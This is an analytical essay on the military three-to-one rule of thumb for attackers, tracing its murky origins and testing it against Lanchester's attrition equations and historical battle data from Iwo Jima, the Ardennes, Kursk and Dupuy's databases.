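# The three-to-one rule and the measured advantage of the defender in battle

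## What the rule claims and where it came from

The three-to-one rule is a rule of thumb in military planning that an attacker needs about three times the defender's strength to win. Officers learn it in staff courses, army manuals include versions of it, and historians use it to judge whether an offensive had a chance. It puts a number on the older and broader idea that defenders have an advantage over attackers. That number affects judgments about how small a defending army can safely be and how few troops an attacker can bring and still hope to win.

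The military historian Woodford, in *TDI Friday Read*, gives the rule in its usual form, that an attacker needs a 3:1 preponderance to win. Karl-Heinz Frieser words it more loosely in a history of the 1940 campaign in France, quoted by Lawrence in *The 3-to-1 Rule in Histories*. He wrote that the attacker should have 3:1, and more against fortifications such as the Maginot Line. A German history of the Second World War, quoted in the Dupuy Institute's *The 3-to-1 Rule in Recent History Books* (2018), makes a different claim, that 3:1 gives the attacker only "a chance of success", and only at the tactical level, the level of single fights.

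### Several rules under one name

The three-to-one rule can mean that an attacker needs 3:1 to win, or that an attacker with 3:1 can count on winning. If 60 of 100 attacks at 2:1 succeeded, they would refute the first version but not the second, which only a run of failures at 3:1 could refute. Many soldiers hold the second version, and Trevor Dupuy, a retired US Army colonel who spent decades compiling records of battles, described their rule that way. In a passage that the Dupuy Institute reprints, he paired it with a rule for the defender, who can expect success if he has at least half the attacker's numbers. Between 2:1 and 3:1, then, neither side could be confident.

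In a third reading, printed in a 1991 US Army staff-college text, an attack at 3:1 has an even chance of success. An officer who takes the rule as a promise of success would expect almost no attacks at that ratio to fail, while one who takes it as even odds would want well over 3:1 before attacking, yet both would say they were following the three-to-one rule.

The remaining versions concern losses rather than who wins. In 1992 Patrick Allen, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that works for the US military, stated that at 3:1, in mixed terrain and against prepared defences, attacker and defender lose equal fractions of their forces. Christopher Lawrence, who directs the Dupuy Institute (a non-profit that Dupuy founded to study combat records), compared this with two older rules from the US Army's *Maneuver Control* manuals in an article that the institute reprints.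 Under the 1958 manual, losses are inversely proportional to combat power, so an attacker with three times the defender's power suffers a third of the defender's losses. A table in the 1967 edition, for armoured forces only, gives both sides equal losses in absolute numbers at 3:1.

Comparing these rules requires two ratios. The *force ratio* is the attacker's strength divided by the defender's, so 3:1 means three attackers for each defender, and a ratio below 1 means the attacker has the smaller force. The *exchange ratio* is the attacker's losses divided by the defender's. Suppose 300 attackers meet 100 defenders (men or tanks, depending on the rule), and the defenders lose 10.

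| Version of the rule at 3:1 | Attacker's losses | Defender's losses | Exchange ratio | Fraction lost, attacker and defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal fractions (RAND, 1992) | 30 | 10 | 3 | 10% and 10% |
| Equal numbers (armour, 1967) | 10 | 10 | 1 | 3.3% and 10% |
| Inverse to combat power (1958) | about 3 | 10 | 0.33 | 1.1% and 10% |

For the same fight, the attacker's predicted losses differ by a factor of nine.

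The last column rests on a comparison of fractional losses. If *A* attackers lose *a* and *D* defenders lose *d*, the attacker's fractional loss divided by the defender's is (*a*/*A*) ÷ (*d*/*D*), which equals (*a*/*d*) ÷ (*A*/*D*), or the exchange ratio divided by the force ratio. The two sides lose equal fractions when the force ratio equals the exchange ratio. This is the *break-even force ratio*, and neither side gains from a fight at that ratio. In the RAND version, 300 attackers against 100 defenders becomes 270 against 90 after a day, which is still 3:1. With equal absolute losses it becomes 290 against 90, or 3.2:1, and the attacker's position improves every day the fight goes on.

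The break-even force ratio, the number of attackers that one defender offsets, is the clearest measure of the defender's advantage. In RAND's version it is 3. Under the 1958 rule the exchange ratio is 1 divided by the force ratio, so the two ratios are equal, and the sides break even, only at 1:1. The rule therefore gives the defender no advantage if it is read as a rule about headcounts. But its unit was combat power, and whoever scored the two sides could in principle have included the defender's position in the score. Dupuy complained that nobody specifies whether the three and the one in rules of this kind are men, weapons, firepower or some other compound.

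Equal fractional losses do not imply even odds of victory, because armies don't reliably give up after losing the same share of their men. *An Examination of Force Ratios* (Christian, 2019) summarises a study of Second World War engagements in which the analyst Janice Fain concluded that casualties do not indicate who succeeds, since willpower and the other options open to a force help decide whether it quits after 100 casualties or after 1,000. A defender with nowhere to retreat to may keep fighting at a loss rate that would make an attacker withdraw.

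### What gets counted

A force ratio depends on the area over which the strengths are measured. The *local force ratio* covers only the sector where the main attack falls, while the *theatre force ratio* covers the whole front or war zone, including reserves. Suppose two armies of 100,000 are each spread evenly over ten sectors. If the attacker thins nine of his sectors from 10,000 men to 7,500 and sends the rest to the tenth, he has 32,500 men there against 10,000. His theatre force ratio is still 1:1, but his local force ratio is 3.25:1. This works only if his 7,500 can hold against 10,000 in each of the other sectors, so he relies on the defender's advantage too. Dupuy described this practice in an extract on the Dupuy Institute's site: commanders strip parts of a force, put those parts on the defensive, and use the men they save at the decisive point. A statement that "the attacker had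 only 1.5 to 1" is therefore of little use unless it specifies which ratio is meant.

Historians who test the rule work from databases of *engagements*, each a recorded fight between two identified forces. At the time of Lawrence's article, the Dupuy Institute's main collections held 243 battles from 1600 to 1900 and 675 division-level engagements from 1904 to 1991. (A division is a formation of very roughly 10,000 to 20,000 soldiers.) In the article, Lawrence bases force ratios on numbers of people and counts the killed, wounded, missing and captured as losses, excluding disease and accidents.

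What counts as a "win" varies between collections. In the Dupuy Institute's *The U.S. Army Three-to-One Rule* (2019), Lawrence counts the 1944 attacks in which the attacker advanced as wins for the attacker. In a smaller collection, the Dupuy Institute notes two engagements that its coders entered as draws although the attacker advanced. Counting advances as wins also ignores casualties. An attacker who gains two kilometres but loses three men for each defender lost is recorded as the winner, even though the attack may have weakened his side's position in the war. One reader who commented on Lawrence's post about histories argued that analysts would do better to treat outcomes as a continuous scale. This seems right, though most of the available tests use wins and losses.

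Dupuy also saw that commanders' decisions about when to fight skew the records. An attacker who expects to lose generally does not attack, and a defender who expects to lose withdraws if he can. The commanders in the recorded attacks at 1.2:1 mostly had some reason for confidence, such as surprise or better troops, so their success rate overstates what an ordinary attacker could expect at that ratio.

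### Why the defender should have an advantage at all

Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian general whose *On War* appeared in 1832, held that defence is the stronger form of war. The usual reasons are physical. A defender in a trench or behind a wall exposes little of his body, while the attacker has to leave cover and cross the ground between them, and he shoots badly while moving. A defender with enough time can create a *prepared defence*, a position dug and planned before the attack. He measures the ranges, lays mines, cuts back whatever blocks his view and tells his artillery where the enemy will have to pass. He also knows the ground because he chose it. Captain Brandon Morgan of the US Army, quoted by the Dupuy Institute, attributes the advantage largely to the defender's ability to occupy the key terrain first, and adds that it is greatest when there is time to prepare.

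In a comment under the Dupuy Institute's *The Source of the U.S. Army Three-to-One Rule* (2019), a former tank company commander roughly calculates how much attackers can lose through exposure alone, warning that he made up the figures that morning. Fourteen defending tanks each fire four rounds a minute. Three in four rounds hit, and three in four hits destroy the target, so the defenders destroy about 31 vehicles a minute (14 × 4 × 0.75 × 0.75). The attackers have 45 vehicles, a force ratio of 3.2:1, and stay in view for perhaps four minutes. At that rate, the defenders would destroy them all in about a minute and a half.

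The calculation overstates the defender's advantage because it leaves out return fire, as its author admits, and assumes that no two tanks ever waste a round on the same target. The result depends heavily on the four minutes the attackers are in view. If smoke or shelling cuts that time to one minute, about 14 of the 45 attacking tanks get through, roughly as many as the defender has, even assuming he has lost none. The advantage is large when the defender can see and shoot but shrinks quickly when he can't, so no single number is likely to fit every defence.

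The attacker has advantages of his own. He chooses the time and place, and he can mass troops there before the defender knows where to send his reserves. He may also surprise the defender before any defenses are prepared. These advantages mainly improve the attacker's local force ratio, while the defender's cover and ground reduce how much that ratio helps the attacker once the fighting starts.

### Where the number came from

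The best-known early figure for the weight of numbers is two to one, not three to one, and comes from Clausewitz's *On War* (Book 3, Chapter 8). Clausewitz went through the battles of Frederick the Great and Napoleon to see how often a general had beaten an enemy of twice his strength. He found only two cases, both won by Frederick, at Leuthen with about 30,000 men against 80,000 and at Rossbach with 25,000 against 50,000. Frederick failed at Kolin with 30,000 against 50,000, and Napoleon failed at Leipzig with 160,000 against 280,000. Clausewitz reasoned that if the greatest commanders found a two-to-one disadvantage so hard to overcome, then in ordinary cases a superiority that "need not be over two to one" would be enough for victory, however unfavourable the other circumstances.

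The 3:1 rule did not come from this chapter. Clausewitz was describing what the stronger side can expect, and he said outright that treating superior numbers as a necessary condition of victory would be misreading him. His figures compare the larger army with the smaller, whichever of them attacked, and at Leuthen Frederick attacked at a force ratio of under 0.4. Clausewitz did allow that ten times the defender's numbers could not force some mountain passes, but he thought one could hardly speak of a battle there. His practical advice was to be as strong as possible at the decisive point, which concerns the local force ratio.

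Several writers trace the rule to the American Civil War (1861–1865). Lawrence (2019), in *The U.S. Army Three-to-One Rule versus 49 U.S. Civil War battles*, writes that it "appears to have evolved" out of the war, but he names no founding document. Attackers in his sample were already winning half their battles at little more than 2:1. According to Christian, Dupuy pointed to a letter that President Lincoln sent to his general-in-chief, Henry Halleck, in September 1863.

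The letter survives, but it gives a different ratio, three to two. In the letter, printed in *Series I Volume XXIX-II Serial 49*, Lincoln (1863) put George Meade's Union army in Virginia at over 90,000 men and Robert E. Lee's Confederate army at 60,000. He reached the second figure by adding half to Meade's estimate of 40,000 infantry, to account for cavalry, artillery and men on other duties. He wrote that it had "been determined" that the defensive gives so great an advantage that "the three cannot safely attack the two". He reasoned that if 60,000 Confederates could keep 90,000 men out of Richmond, then by the same rule 40,000 Union soldiers could keep those 60,000 out of Washington, leaving 50,000 free for use elsewhere.

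The letter is weak evidence for the three-to-one rule. It shows that Union commanders believed in a defender's advantage of at least 1.5:1, but it doesn't address what would have happened at 2:1 or 3:1. Lincoln was also reporting his generals' judgement and drawing an awkward conclusion from it, which is not the same as endorsing it.

The evidence better supports a German origin for the number itself. The British official historian James Edmonds, in a 1948 volume that Christian cites, wrote that German doctrine in the Franco-Prussian War of 1870 required odds of 3:1 against a defender of equal training, equipment and morale. No one in this literature dates the figure earlier. But this date rests on a remark made nearly eighty years later, and as far as the citation shows, neither Edmonds nor Christian identifies a study from which the Germans might have derived the figure. The Dupuy Institute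 concludes that the origin is unknown and that no original statement exists that could settle what the rule meant.

The US Army took time to settle on a number. Planners drafting the mobilisation plan of 1941 assumed that an offensive normally required a superiority of 2:1. They applied this to the whole European theatre, found that it would take 700 to 900 Allied divisions, and gave it up in favour of air power and machines. Christian dates the entry of force ratios into army doctrine to 1955, in an earlier edition of *Maneuver Control*, a handbook for the umpires of training exercises. Umpires were to let a unit advance only when it had a decisive superiority of fire. This was generally 3:1 or 4:1, seldom less than 2:1, and 5:1 or more against a defender behind cover with a clear field of fire. Only units actually in the fight counted, so these were local ratios of firepower, not of men.

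Lawrence thinks a group of anonymous writers put together the manual's ratios for refereeing wargames, without any analysis behind them. General Omar Bradley complained that umpires who applied the ratios strictly had taught officers to surrender unnecessarily and give up the initiative.

In Vietnam in the 1960s, the American command under General William Westmoreland began with a standard of ten counterinsurgents for each insurgent. When that proved out of reach, Westmoreland fell back on the conventional 3:1 and justified the change by citing his artillery and aircraft. Christian found no sign that anyone had calculated how much these added to his forces' strength. A method for calculations of that general kind had been in print for half a century, in the equations that the English engineer Frederick Lanchester published during the First World War.

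## Lanchester's equations and their tests on real battles, 1914 to 2004

Lanchester wanted to prove with numbers that a commander should concentrate his forces. He proposed his equations in 1914 and set them out in his 1916 book, *Aircraft in Warfare*. Kress (2020) writes in *Lanchester Models for Irregular Warfare* that a Russian mathematician named Osipov developed similar equations at about the same time. Lanchester had air combat in mind, and according to the Dupuy Institute he did not believe that the equations applied to ground combat. Military analysts used them for it anyway, and in 2017 the institute was still criticising a US military simulation, the Joint Theater Level Simulation, for using them to calculate ground losses.

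Unlike the three-to-one rule, Lanchester's equations include the *kill rate*, the number of enemy losses that one soldier or weapon inflicts per unit of time. With it, a claim about force ratios becomes a claim about how much faster defenders kill than attackers do, which researchers can test against records of strengths and losses.

### Aimed fire and the square law

Let A be the number of attackers still fighting and D the number of defenders. Let α be the attacker's kill rate, the number of defenders that one attacker puts out of action per day, and δ the defender's. If both sides aim their fire, then

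dA/dt = −δD  and  dD/dt = −αA

The term dA/dt is the rate at which the attacker's numbers change, and the minus sign means they fall. If 500 defenders each put 0.02 attackers out of action per day, the attacker loses ten men a day, however many attackers are present. Atkinson, Kress and MacKay (2021) list the conditions for this in *Targeting, Deployment and Loss-Tolerance in Lanchester Engagements*: everyone on both sides is in action, aims, knows when he has hit his target and quickly finds another.

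The *square law* follows in three steps:

1. Divide the first equation by the second. Time drops out, leaving dA/dD = δD/(αA).
2. Multiply out, so that each side of the equation contains only one army: αA dA = δD dD.
3. Integrate from the start of the battle, when the numbers were A₀ and D₀, to any later moment: α(A₀² − A²) = δ(D₀² − D²).

In a fight to the finish, the side with the larger product of kill rate and squared starting numbers wins. If 1,000 attackers fight 500 defenders with equal kill rates, the number of attackers left when the last defender falls is √(1,000² − 500²), or about 866. The attackers have lost about 134 men to kill 500. As the smaller side loses men, its fire weakens and the larger side loses men more slowly, so the gap between them widens.

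The same arithmetic supports Lanchester's case for concentration. If the survivors of the 1,000 then meet another 500, they finish with 707 men. If the 1,000 had met all 1,000 enemies at once, the fight would have been even. A commander who can fight the two halves of an enemy force separately therefore wins a battle he would otherwise have drawn.

At the break-even force ratio, each side loses the same fraction of its force per day, so δD/A = αA/D. The break-even ratio is therefore A/D = √(δ/α), the square root of the defender's advantage in kill rate.

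### Duels, unaimed fire and the linear law

Lanchester contrasted this with ancient warfare, which he pictured as a series of duels. If *n* pairs are fighting at any moment, the attacker loses *n*δ men per day and the defender *n*α. Extra men wait behind the front rank and serve only as replacements.

Unaimed fire leads to the same result by another route. A gunner who shells a wood without seeing anyone in it hits more men when the wood holds more men, so each side's losses depend on the target's numbers as well as the shooter's:

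dA/dt = −δAD  and  dD/dt = −αAD

The kill rates here instead count losses per shooter for each enemy present. Dividing one equation by the other gives dA/dD = δ/α, for duels and unaimed fire alike, and integrating gives the *linear law*: α(A₀ − A) = δ(D₀ − D). With equal kill rates, 1,000 attackers against 500 defenders now lose one man for each man they kill, and 500 attackers survive. The break-even force ratio is δ/α, with no square root.

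The two laws differ most clearly in the exchange ratio, which is δ/α under the linear law, whatever the size of either army. Under the square law it is δ/α divided by the force ratio, so an attacker who doubles his numbers halves his losses for each defender he kills. The 1958 *Maneuver Control* manual's rule that losses are inversely proportional to combat power is the square law with equal kill rates, if combat power means the number of troops.

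### What three to one requires

If the break-even force ratio is 3, each defender must kill three times as fast as each attacker under the linear law and nine times as fast under the square law. The factor is nine under the square law because three attackers shoot at each defender, which triples the defenders' losses, and the defenders must also kill three attackers for each man they lose if both sides are to lose the same fraction of their force.

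| Defender's kill rate as a multiple of the attacker's | Break-even force ratio, square law | Break-even force ratio, linear law |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.7 | 3 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 5 |
| 9 | 3 | 9 |

The tank company commander's rough calculation in the previous section left out return fire, which the square law can include. Each of his 14 defending tanks destroyed 2.25 vehicles a minute, and 45 vehicles attacked them. The force ratio of 3.2 has a square of about 10, so the attackers would break even if each of them destroyed about 0.22 tanks a minute, or one every four and a half minutes. Although the attackers in his scenario were all destroyed within a minute and a half, that rate seems low.

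Atkinson and colleagues calculate how ordinary handicaps could produce close to a ninefold difference between two armies with the same weapons. If the defenders aim, while the attackers cannot tell live defenders from dead ones and waste fire on the dead, the attackers need twice the defenders' kill rate or 1.4 times their numbers to reach parity. If, in addition, only a third of the attackers can get into action at once, and they break off after losing three quarters of their force while the defenders fight to the last man, the attackers need about four times the kill rate or twice the numbers. If they also spread their fire over 2.2 times as many positions as there are defenders, the same formula gives a required ratio of three to one in numbers.

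Parity in these calculations means that both sides reach their limits at the same moment, a slightly different test from equal daily fractions. Atkinson and colleagues offer the handicaps as a theoretical setting for the three-to-one rule. They chose the values to illustrate the formula and did not measure them in battle, so the calculation makes a ratio of three plausible but does not confirm it.

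Their example of a narrow road shows how much the answer depends on terrain. In Lebanon in 1982, about six Syrian tanks at the village of Ein-A-Tinna met an Israeli battalion of 30 tanks on a mountain road where only the leading tank could fire. In Kress's equations for such a column, if kill rates are equal, the number of tanks the attackers lose is half the square of the number of defending tanks. Against six defenders they would lose 18, so in theory a battalion of 30 could have forced the road. The battalion commander turned back after three tanks were hit, unwilling to accept losses anywhere near 18.

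### Iwo Jima

Engel's *A Verification of Lanchester's Law* (1954) was the first test of the equations on daily records. It used the battle for Iwo Jima, a Pacific island that US Marines took from 21,500 Japanese defenders in February and March 1945. The defenders had spent months preparing caves, concrete positions and ranged mortars, and they received no reinforcements. The American records give losses for every day of the battle. For the Japanese, Engel had only their starting strength, and he assumed that nobody was left at the end.

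He used the aimed-fire equations, with an added term for American reinforcements. He counted 54,000 Americans ashore at the start, 6,000 more on the third day and 13,000 more on the sixth. He divided total Japanese losses by the sum of the daily American strengths to get an American kill rate of 0.0106. He used that rate to calculate how many Japanese remained each day, then divided total American losses by the sum of those daily strengths to get a Japanese kill rate of 0.0544. At these rates, a hundred Americans put about one Japanese soldier out of action per day, while a hundred Japanese put more than five Americans out of action.

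The ratio between the two rates is 5.1, so the break-even force ratio is about 2.3. This is a large advantage for the defender, but less than three to one, on ground that suited defence about as well as any. The Americans landed at 2.5:1, so under Engel's rates they were above break-even from the first day, and they put 3.4 men ashore in all for each defender.

Engel judged the fit by eye. Stymfal (2022), in *Revisiting Engel's Verification of Lanchester's Square Law*, scored it with R², a measure that reaches 1 when a fitted curve accounts for all the variation in the data, and got 0.9937. He then searched by computer for the best version of each law:

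| Law | R² | Break-even force ratio implied by the fitted kill rates |
|---|---|---|
| Square, Engel's rates | 0.9937 | 2.3 |
| Square, best fit | 0.9944 | 2.2 |
| Linear, best fit | 0.9027 | 1.0 |
| Logarithmic, best fit | 0.9414 | none |

Under the *logarithmic law*, which Lanchester did not propose, each side's losses depend only on its own numbers. The law has no break-even force ratio, because adding men does not change the fraction of its force that either side loses.

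The gap between 2.3 and 1.0 arises because the two sides lost almost equal numbers of men. By Stymfal's figures, the Americans lost about 20,900 killed, wounded or missing, and the Japanese lost nearly all of their 21,500. Under the square law, an army that outnumbers its enemy by more than two to one should do far better than an even exchange, so the American losses imply a very high Japanese kill rate. Under the linear law, a bigger army is also a bigger target, so equal losses imply equal kill rates.

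The square law fits better here, and the concentration of both armies on a small island is a physical reason to prefer it. But an R² of 0.99 is weaker evidence than it seems. There is no daily record of Japanese strength, so the fitted Japanese curve only has to be right at the start and end of the battle. Stymfal's program also computes R² from a regression of the real strengths on the fitted ones, so a curve that is consistently too low can still have a high R², as his linear fit did. When he let the exponents in the equations vary freely, a wide range of them gave an R² above 0.99.

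Samz (1972), in *Some Comments on Engel's "A Verification of Lanchester's Law"*, revised the timing of the first day's landings and found that the equations still fitted closely. The equations also assume a constant kill rate, but Stymfal calculated the Japanese rate for each day and found that it varied widely, with a significant downward trend over the 36 days. The trend disappeared when he dropped the last week, after the Americans had declared the island secure, which supports Engel's decision to leave that week out when he estimated the Japanese rate. Stymfal also warns that Iwo Jima was an extremely rare kind of battle, fought continuously to the death, in which neither side switched between attack and defence.

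### Many battles at once

Most battles left no daily records, only each side's starting strength and total losses. D. Willard used such figures in a 1962 report for the Research Analysis Corporation on battles from 1618 to 1905. *The Lanchester Equations and Historical Warfare* (Fain, 1977) describes his method and repeats it on newer data.

Willard plotted the logarithm of the ratio of side N's losses to side M's against the logarithm of the ratio of M's starting strength to N's. If the square law held, doubling M's relative strength would double N's relative losses, and the plotted line would have a slope of 1. If the linear law held, relative strength would not affect relative losses, and the slope would be 0. A mixture of the two kinds of fighting should produce a slope between 0 and 1. (Fain's article swaps the slopes for the two laws, but the derivation above gives the order used here.)

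Depending on how he divided the data, Willard got slopes from −0.27 to −0.87, mostly around −0.5. At −0.5, an army that outnumbers its enemy four to one, with troops of equal quality, loses two men for each man it kills. Willard wrote that if the equations held, soldiers would have to become deadlier as their own side lost men. He concluded that his analysis did not justify using the equations for large battles. In the 1980s the analyst Joshua Epstein rejected them altogether.

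The selection effect that Dupuy noticed probably explains part of the negative slope. If heavily outnumbered generals fight mainly when they hold strong positions or have better troops, having fewer troops will appear to help in the records.

Fain's sample avoided some of the problems of Willard's. She used 60 engagements from the Italian campaign of 1943 and 1944. Most lasted two or three days, so the forces were fighting for most of the time counted. Her data also recorded who attacked, which Willard's did not. The attacker won 34 engagements and the defender 23, and the outcome of three was unclear. The slope was −0.594, in the middle of Willard's range.

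Her fitted line predicts almost equal losses at equal strength, which implies a break-even force ratio of about 1. At 3:1 it gives an exchange ratio of about 1.9, which is worse for the attacker than the equal losses in the US Army's 1967 table for armour but better than the three-for-one losses in RAND's version of the rule. These figures are weak evidence, though. The correlation was −0.26, so relative numbers accounted for only about 7% of the variation in relative losses.

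Fain then replaced the headcounts with scores for combat power. Dupuy's research group, the Historical Evaluation and Research Organization, had calculated these scores from weapons, terrain, posture, weather and sometimes morale. The slope rose to 0.466, about midway between the two laws. She regarded this as only an apparent improvement, because the scores fit into Lanchester's equations only under a strange definition of a kill rate.

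The results varied with the defender's posture. In fortified positions, defenders killed at almost three times the attackers' rate, which would put the break-even ratio at about 1.7 under the square law and 3 under the linear law. Defenders also had the higher kill rate in delaying actions, where they give ground slowly. In hasty and prepared defences, the attackers appeared to have the advantage. This is hard to reconcile with RAND's version of the rule, which applies specifically to prepared defences. But the equations fitted the data only loosely, and Fain called her conclusions about posture very tentative. Alan Washburn, a critic of her paper, also pointed out that kill rates under the two laws have different units, so they need to be compared with care.

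In her scatterplots of hasty defences, seven engagements lay along a curve on which defenders lost unusually many men for the size of the attack. The Germans had made five of those seven attacks, which suggests that the headcounts missed the effect of tactics. She concluded that tactics have an important effect on losses and that analysts had neglected them.

Tests on the Korean War gave mixed results too. Fain cites a 1970 study she co-wrote that predicted casualties to within 1 to 13 percent when its simulated units had to follow the tactics of the real ones. The accuracy is less impressive because the method forced the fit to be right at the beginning and end of each battle. Hartley and Helmbold (1995), in *Validating Lanchester's square law and other attrition models*, tested the square law against American losses in the Inchon–Seoul campaign of 1950. A single square law with constant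 kill rates did not fit. Dividing the campaign into three battles of six or seven days, each with its own rates, gave a better fit, but they regarded the law as neither proven nor disproved.

### The Ardennes and Kursk

Two databases gave analysts daily figures for both sides, which Engel had lacked. The US Army's Ardennes database, finished in 1989, covers the German offensive of December 1944 and the Allied counterattack. The Kursk database, finished in 1996, draws on German and Russian archives and covers 15 days of the tank battle of July 1943.

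Analysts fitted both with a general version of the equations in which the exponents are free:

dA/dt = −δDᵖA^q  and  dD/dt = −αAᵖD^q

The exponent p measures how much the shooter's numbers matter, and q how much the target's do. The square law has p = 1 and q = 0, the linear law has both equal to 1, and the logarithmic law has p = 0 and q = 1. The two sides break even, losing equal fractions of their forces, when (A/D)^(p−q+1) = δ/α. The force ratio A/D is therefore raised to the power 2 under the square law, 1 under the linear law and 0 under the logarithmic law.

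Bracken (1995), in *Lanchester models of the Ardennes campaign*, combined tanks, armoured personnel carriers, artillery and men into one weighted strength for each side. He used only 10 of the 33 days because the intensity of the fighting varied so much over the rest. He searched a grid of parameter values for the set with the smallest squared errors, and the linear law fitted in all four versions of his model. An Allied soldier was more effective than a German one when he counted only combat troops, but the two were equal when he included support troops, and he inferred that the Allies had put more of their men in support.

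Two of Bracken's models included a factor for which side was attacking, and it favoured the attacker. Although this appears to contradict the three-to-one rule, it can coexist with a defender's advantage in each sector, because his strength figures cover each side's whole force in the campaign. An attacker who masses at a few points wins those fights through a high local force ratio, and that success shows up in the campaign-wide figures as a higher kill rate. In the 1990s, Paul Davis of RAND took up the separate problem of what a force ratio in one sector implies for a whole front.

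Fricker (1998), in *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign*, reanalyzed the same campaign, including all the days, adding air sorties and using regression instead of the grid search. Neither the linear nor the square law fitted. According to Stymfal, Fricker's best fit had p = 0 and q = 3, so a side's losses grew with the cube of its own numbers and did not depend on the enemy's. Taken literally, this means that a larger army loses a larger fraction of its men. The result is more likely due to how he arranged the data. Dinges (2001), in *Exploring the Validation of Lanchester Equations for the Battle of Kursk*, reports that Fricker counted all reinforcements as present from the start. Each army's strength then declined slowly, and if losses dropped much faster as the fighting died down, only a large exponent could relate losses to strength.

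*Fitting Lanchester's square law to the Ardennes Campaign* (Hung, Yang and colleagues, 2005) improved on Bracken's result by using an extended form of the square law, with an attack factor and a date on which the attacker and defender switched roles.

At Kursk, Dinges asked whether it mattered which troops an analyst counted. He built one data set from all combat units, one from units in contact with the enemy, and one from units that were actually fighting. The equations fitted best when he counted only the units that were fighting. These are his results for those units:

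| Fit | p | q | p − q + 1 | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracken's grid search | 1.7 | 0.5 | 2.2 | 0.38 |
| Regression on logarithms | 0.57 | 1.69 | −0.1 | 0.55 |
| Square law | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.29 |
| Linear law | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.62 |
| Logarithmic law | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.54 |

The linear law fit best, and Dinges considered this one of the few cases in which a basic Lanchester law matched a real battle in such aggregated data. But a side's own numbers predicted its losses almost as well as both sides' numbers together. The grid search and the regression gave very different estimates of how much numbers matter, one slightly more than under the square law and the other almost nothing.

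The kill rates in Dinges's linear fit differ by a factor of 3.5. The higher rate must have been German, because Soviet losses were much heavier, although the Germans spent the first half of the period attacking. The difference is at least as likely to reflect training, leadership and equipment as a large advantage for the attacker, and a fit to a single battle cannot separate those factors from the effect of a defensive position. The fit to Iwo Jima has the same weakness, since the Japanese kill rate there reflects both the caves and the quality of the men in them.

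In *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes*, Lucas and Turkes (2004) analysed the two battles together and searched systematically for the best parameters. Many different versions of the equations fitted about equally well. The square, linear and logarithmic laws all fitted poorly, and none was consistently better than the others. No law with constant kill rates fitted very well. In *The effect of battle circumstances on fitting Lanchester equations*, Lucas and Dinges (2004) divided Kursk into its historical phases, and by Stymfal's account they found that the linear law fitted the combat units best. They still reported no consensus on whether any Lanchester law governs losses at this scale.

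### Why the fits disagree

Part of the reason is a shortage of data. Kursk provides 14 usable days, and the general equations have four unknowns even if analysts treat each army as uniform. That is too few days to estimate separate kill rates for tanks, guns and infantry, so analysts add the weapons together using weights chosen by judgement. The results are not very sensitive to these weights. When Dinges replaced his best weights with Bracken's and left the other parameters alone, R² fell only from 0.62 to 0.55.

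A deeper problem is that the size of an army changes little during a battle while its losses change a great deal. At Iwo Jima the American force stayed between about 51,000 and 66,000 men, but its daily losses ran from nearly 1,900 on the second day to none near the end. Most of that variation came from how hard the two sides were fighting, which the equations leave out when they hold kill rates constant. With so little variation in troop numbers, their effect on losses is hard to estimate. The result then depends heavily on which days the analyst includes, as it did when Bracken used ten days of the Ardennes and Fricker used all of them.

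It is also hard to tell which exponents fit best. Turker Turkes, in a thesis that Dinges describes, calculated the error for each combination of p and q at Kursk and found that it barely changed near the best fit, so small changes in handling the data changed the estimates a lot. The fitting method matters too. The regressions minimise errors in the logarithms of losses, while R² measures errors in the losses themselves. As a result, in Dinges's results a regression with unrestricted exponents had a lower R² than the linear law.

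Willard had suggested another reason in 1962. A large battle consists of many small fights, some with aimed fire and others with shells falling on unseen men, so the total need not follow either law. Chance is a smaller problem. According to Taylor's *Lanchester-Type Models of Warfare* (1980), the equations closely approximate the average result of versions of the equations in which each kill is random, except when very few men are fighting.

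The Dupuy Institute concludes from the failed tests that the equations cannot reproduce real combat. That goes somewhat too far, since they fit the battle of Iwo Jima, but the institute is right that they are a poor basis for predicting losses in a large campaign. Lucas and Turkes write, more mildly, that with the right coefficients any of the three laws gives about the same result.

This holds only for force ratios close to those in the data. Suppose the Americans had landed 30,000 men on Iwo Jima, a force ratio of 1.4:1, and sent no reinforcements. With Engel's kill rates, the square law predicts that the Japanese would have destroyed the landing force and had about 17,000 men left. Stymfal's best linear fit predicts that the Americans would have taken the island and had about 8,000 left.

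## Dupuy's battle records and his estimate of the defender's advantage, 1960s to 1987

Trevor Dupuy tried to separate the value of a defensive position from the quality of the troops who held it. A kill rate fitted to one battle cannot separate the two. He collected records of hundreds of battles, assigned a multiplier to each circumstance of a battle, and attributed whatever the multipliers did not explain to the quality of the armies.

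Dupuy commanded artillery in Burma during the Second World War. In 1962 he founded the Historical Evaluation and Research Organization (HERO), whose combat scores Fain used and which worked largely under contract to the US military. HERO's 1964 Army study of weapon lethality became the starting point for his theory of combat, according to the Dupuy Institute's *Trevor Dupuy's Definitions of Lethality*. Dupuy concluded that weapons had become far more lethal since 1600 while the average share of an army lost per day of battle had fallen, because armies had spread out and changed the way they fought. By his figures, loss rates in the Arab–Israeli War of 1973 were much like those in the hard-fought battles of the Second World War. If armies adapt to new weapons in this way, a battle from 1863 can help to estimate what a defensive position was worth in 1943.

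### What HERO recorded

In *Consistent Scoring of Weapons and Aggregation of Forces*, Taylor (1997) describes Dupuy as essentially the only source of new battle statistics drawn from primary records. The primary records have gaps and contradict one another, so HERO's researchers used military judgement to fill the gaps and choose between conflicting figures.

In 1983 and 1984, HERO prepared a database of 601 battles fought between 1600 and 1973 for the US Army Concepts Analysis Agency, which ran studies and wargames. *Combat History Analysis Study Effort (CHASE)* (Helmbold and Khan, 1986) counts almost 90 items of information for each battle, including the dates, commanders, width of front, terrain, weather, and whether either side achieved surprise. HERO also recorded each side's men, guns, tanks and losses, how far the attacker advanced, and who won. It classified the defender's posture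 as a hasty, prepared or fortified defence, a delaying action or a withdrawal. It also judged which side had the better leadership, training, morale and supplies, and which factors had affected the outcome.

The entry for the battle of Champion's Hill, Mississippi, shows how detailed the records are. Ulysses Grant's Union army attacked John Pemberton's Confederates there on 16 May 1863. Grant had 29,373 men and lost 2,441, while Pemberton had 20,000 and lost 3,851. The Confederates held a hasty defence on rolling ground with mixed cover, and neither side achieved surprise. HERO rated the two armies as comparable in training and morale but gave Grant the advantage in leadership and initiative. It scored Grant 8 out of 10 for accomplishing his mission and Pemberton 4, and recorded a Union victory with an advance of two kilometres. The entry doesn't give the number of guns on either side.

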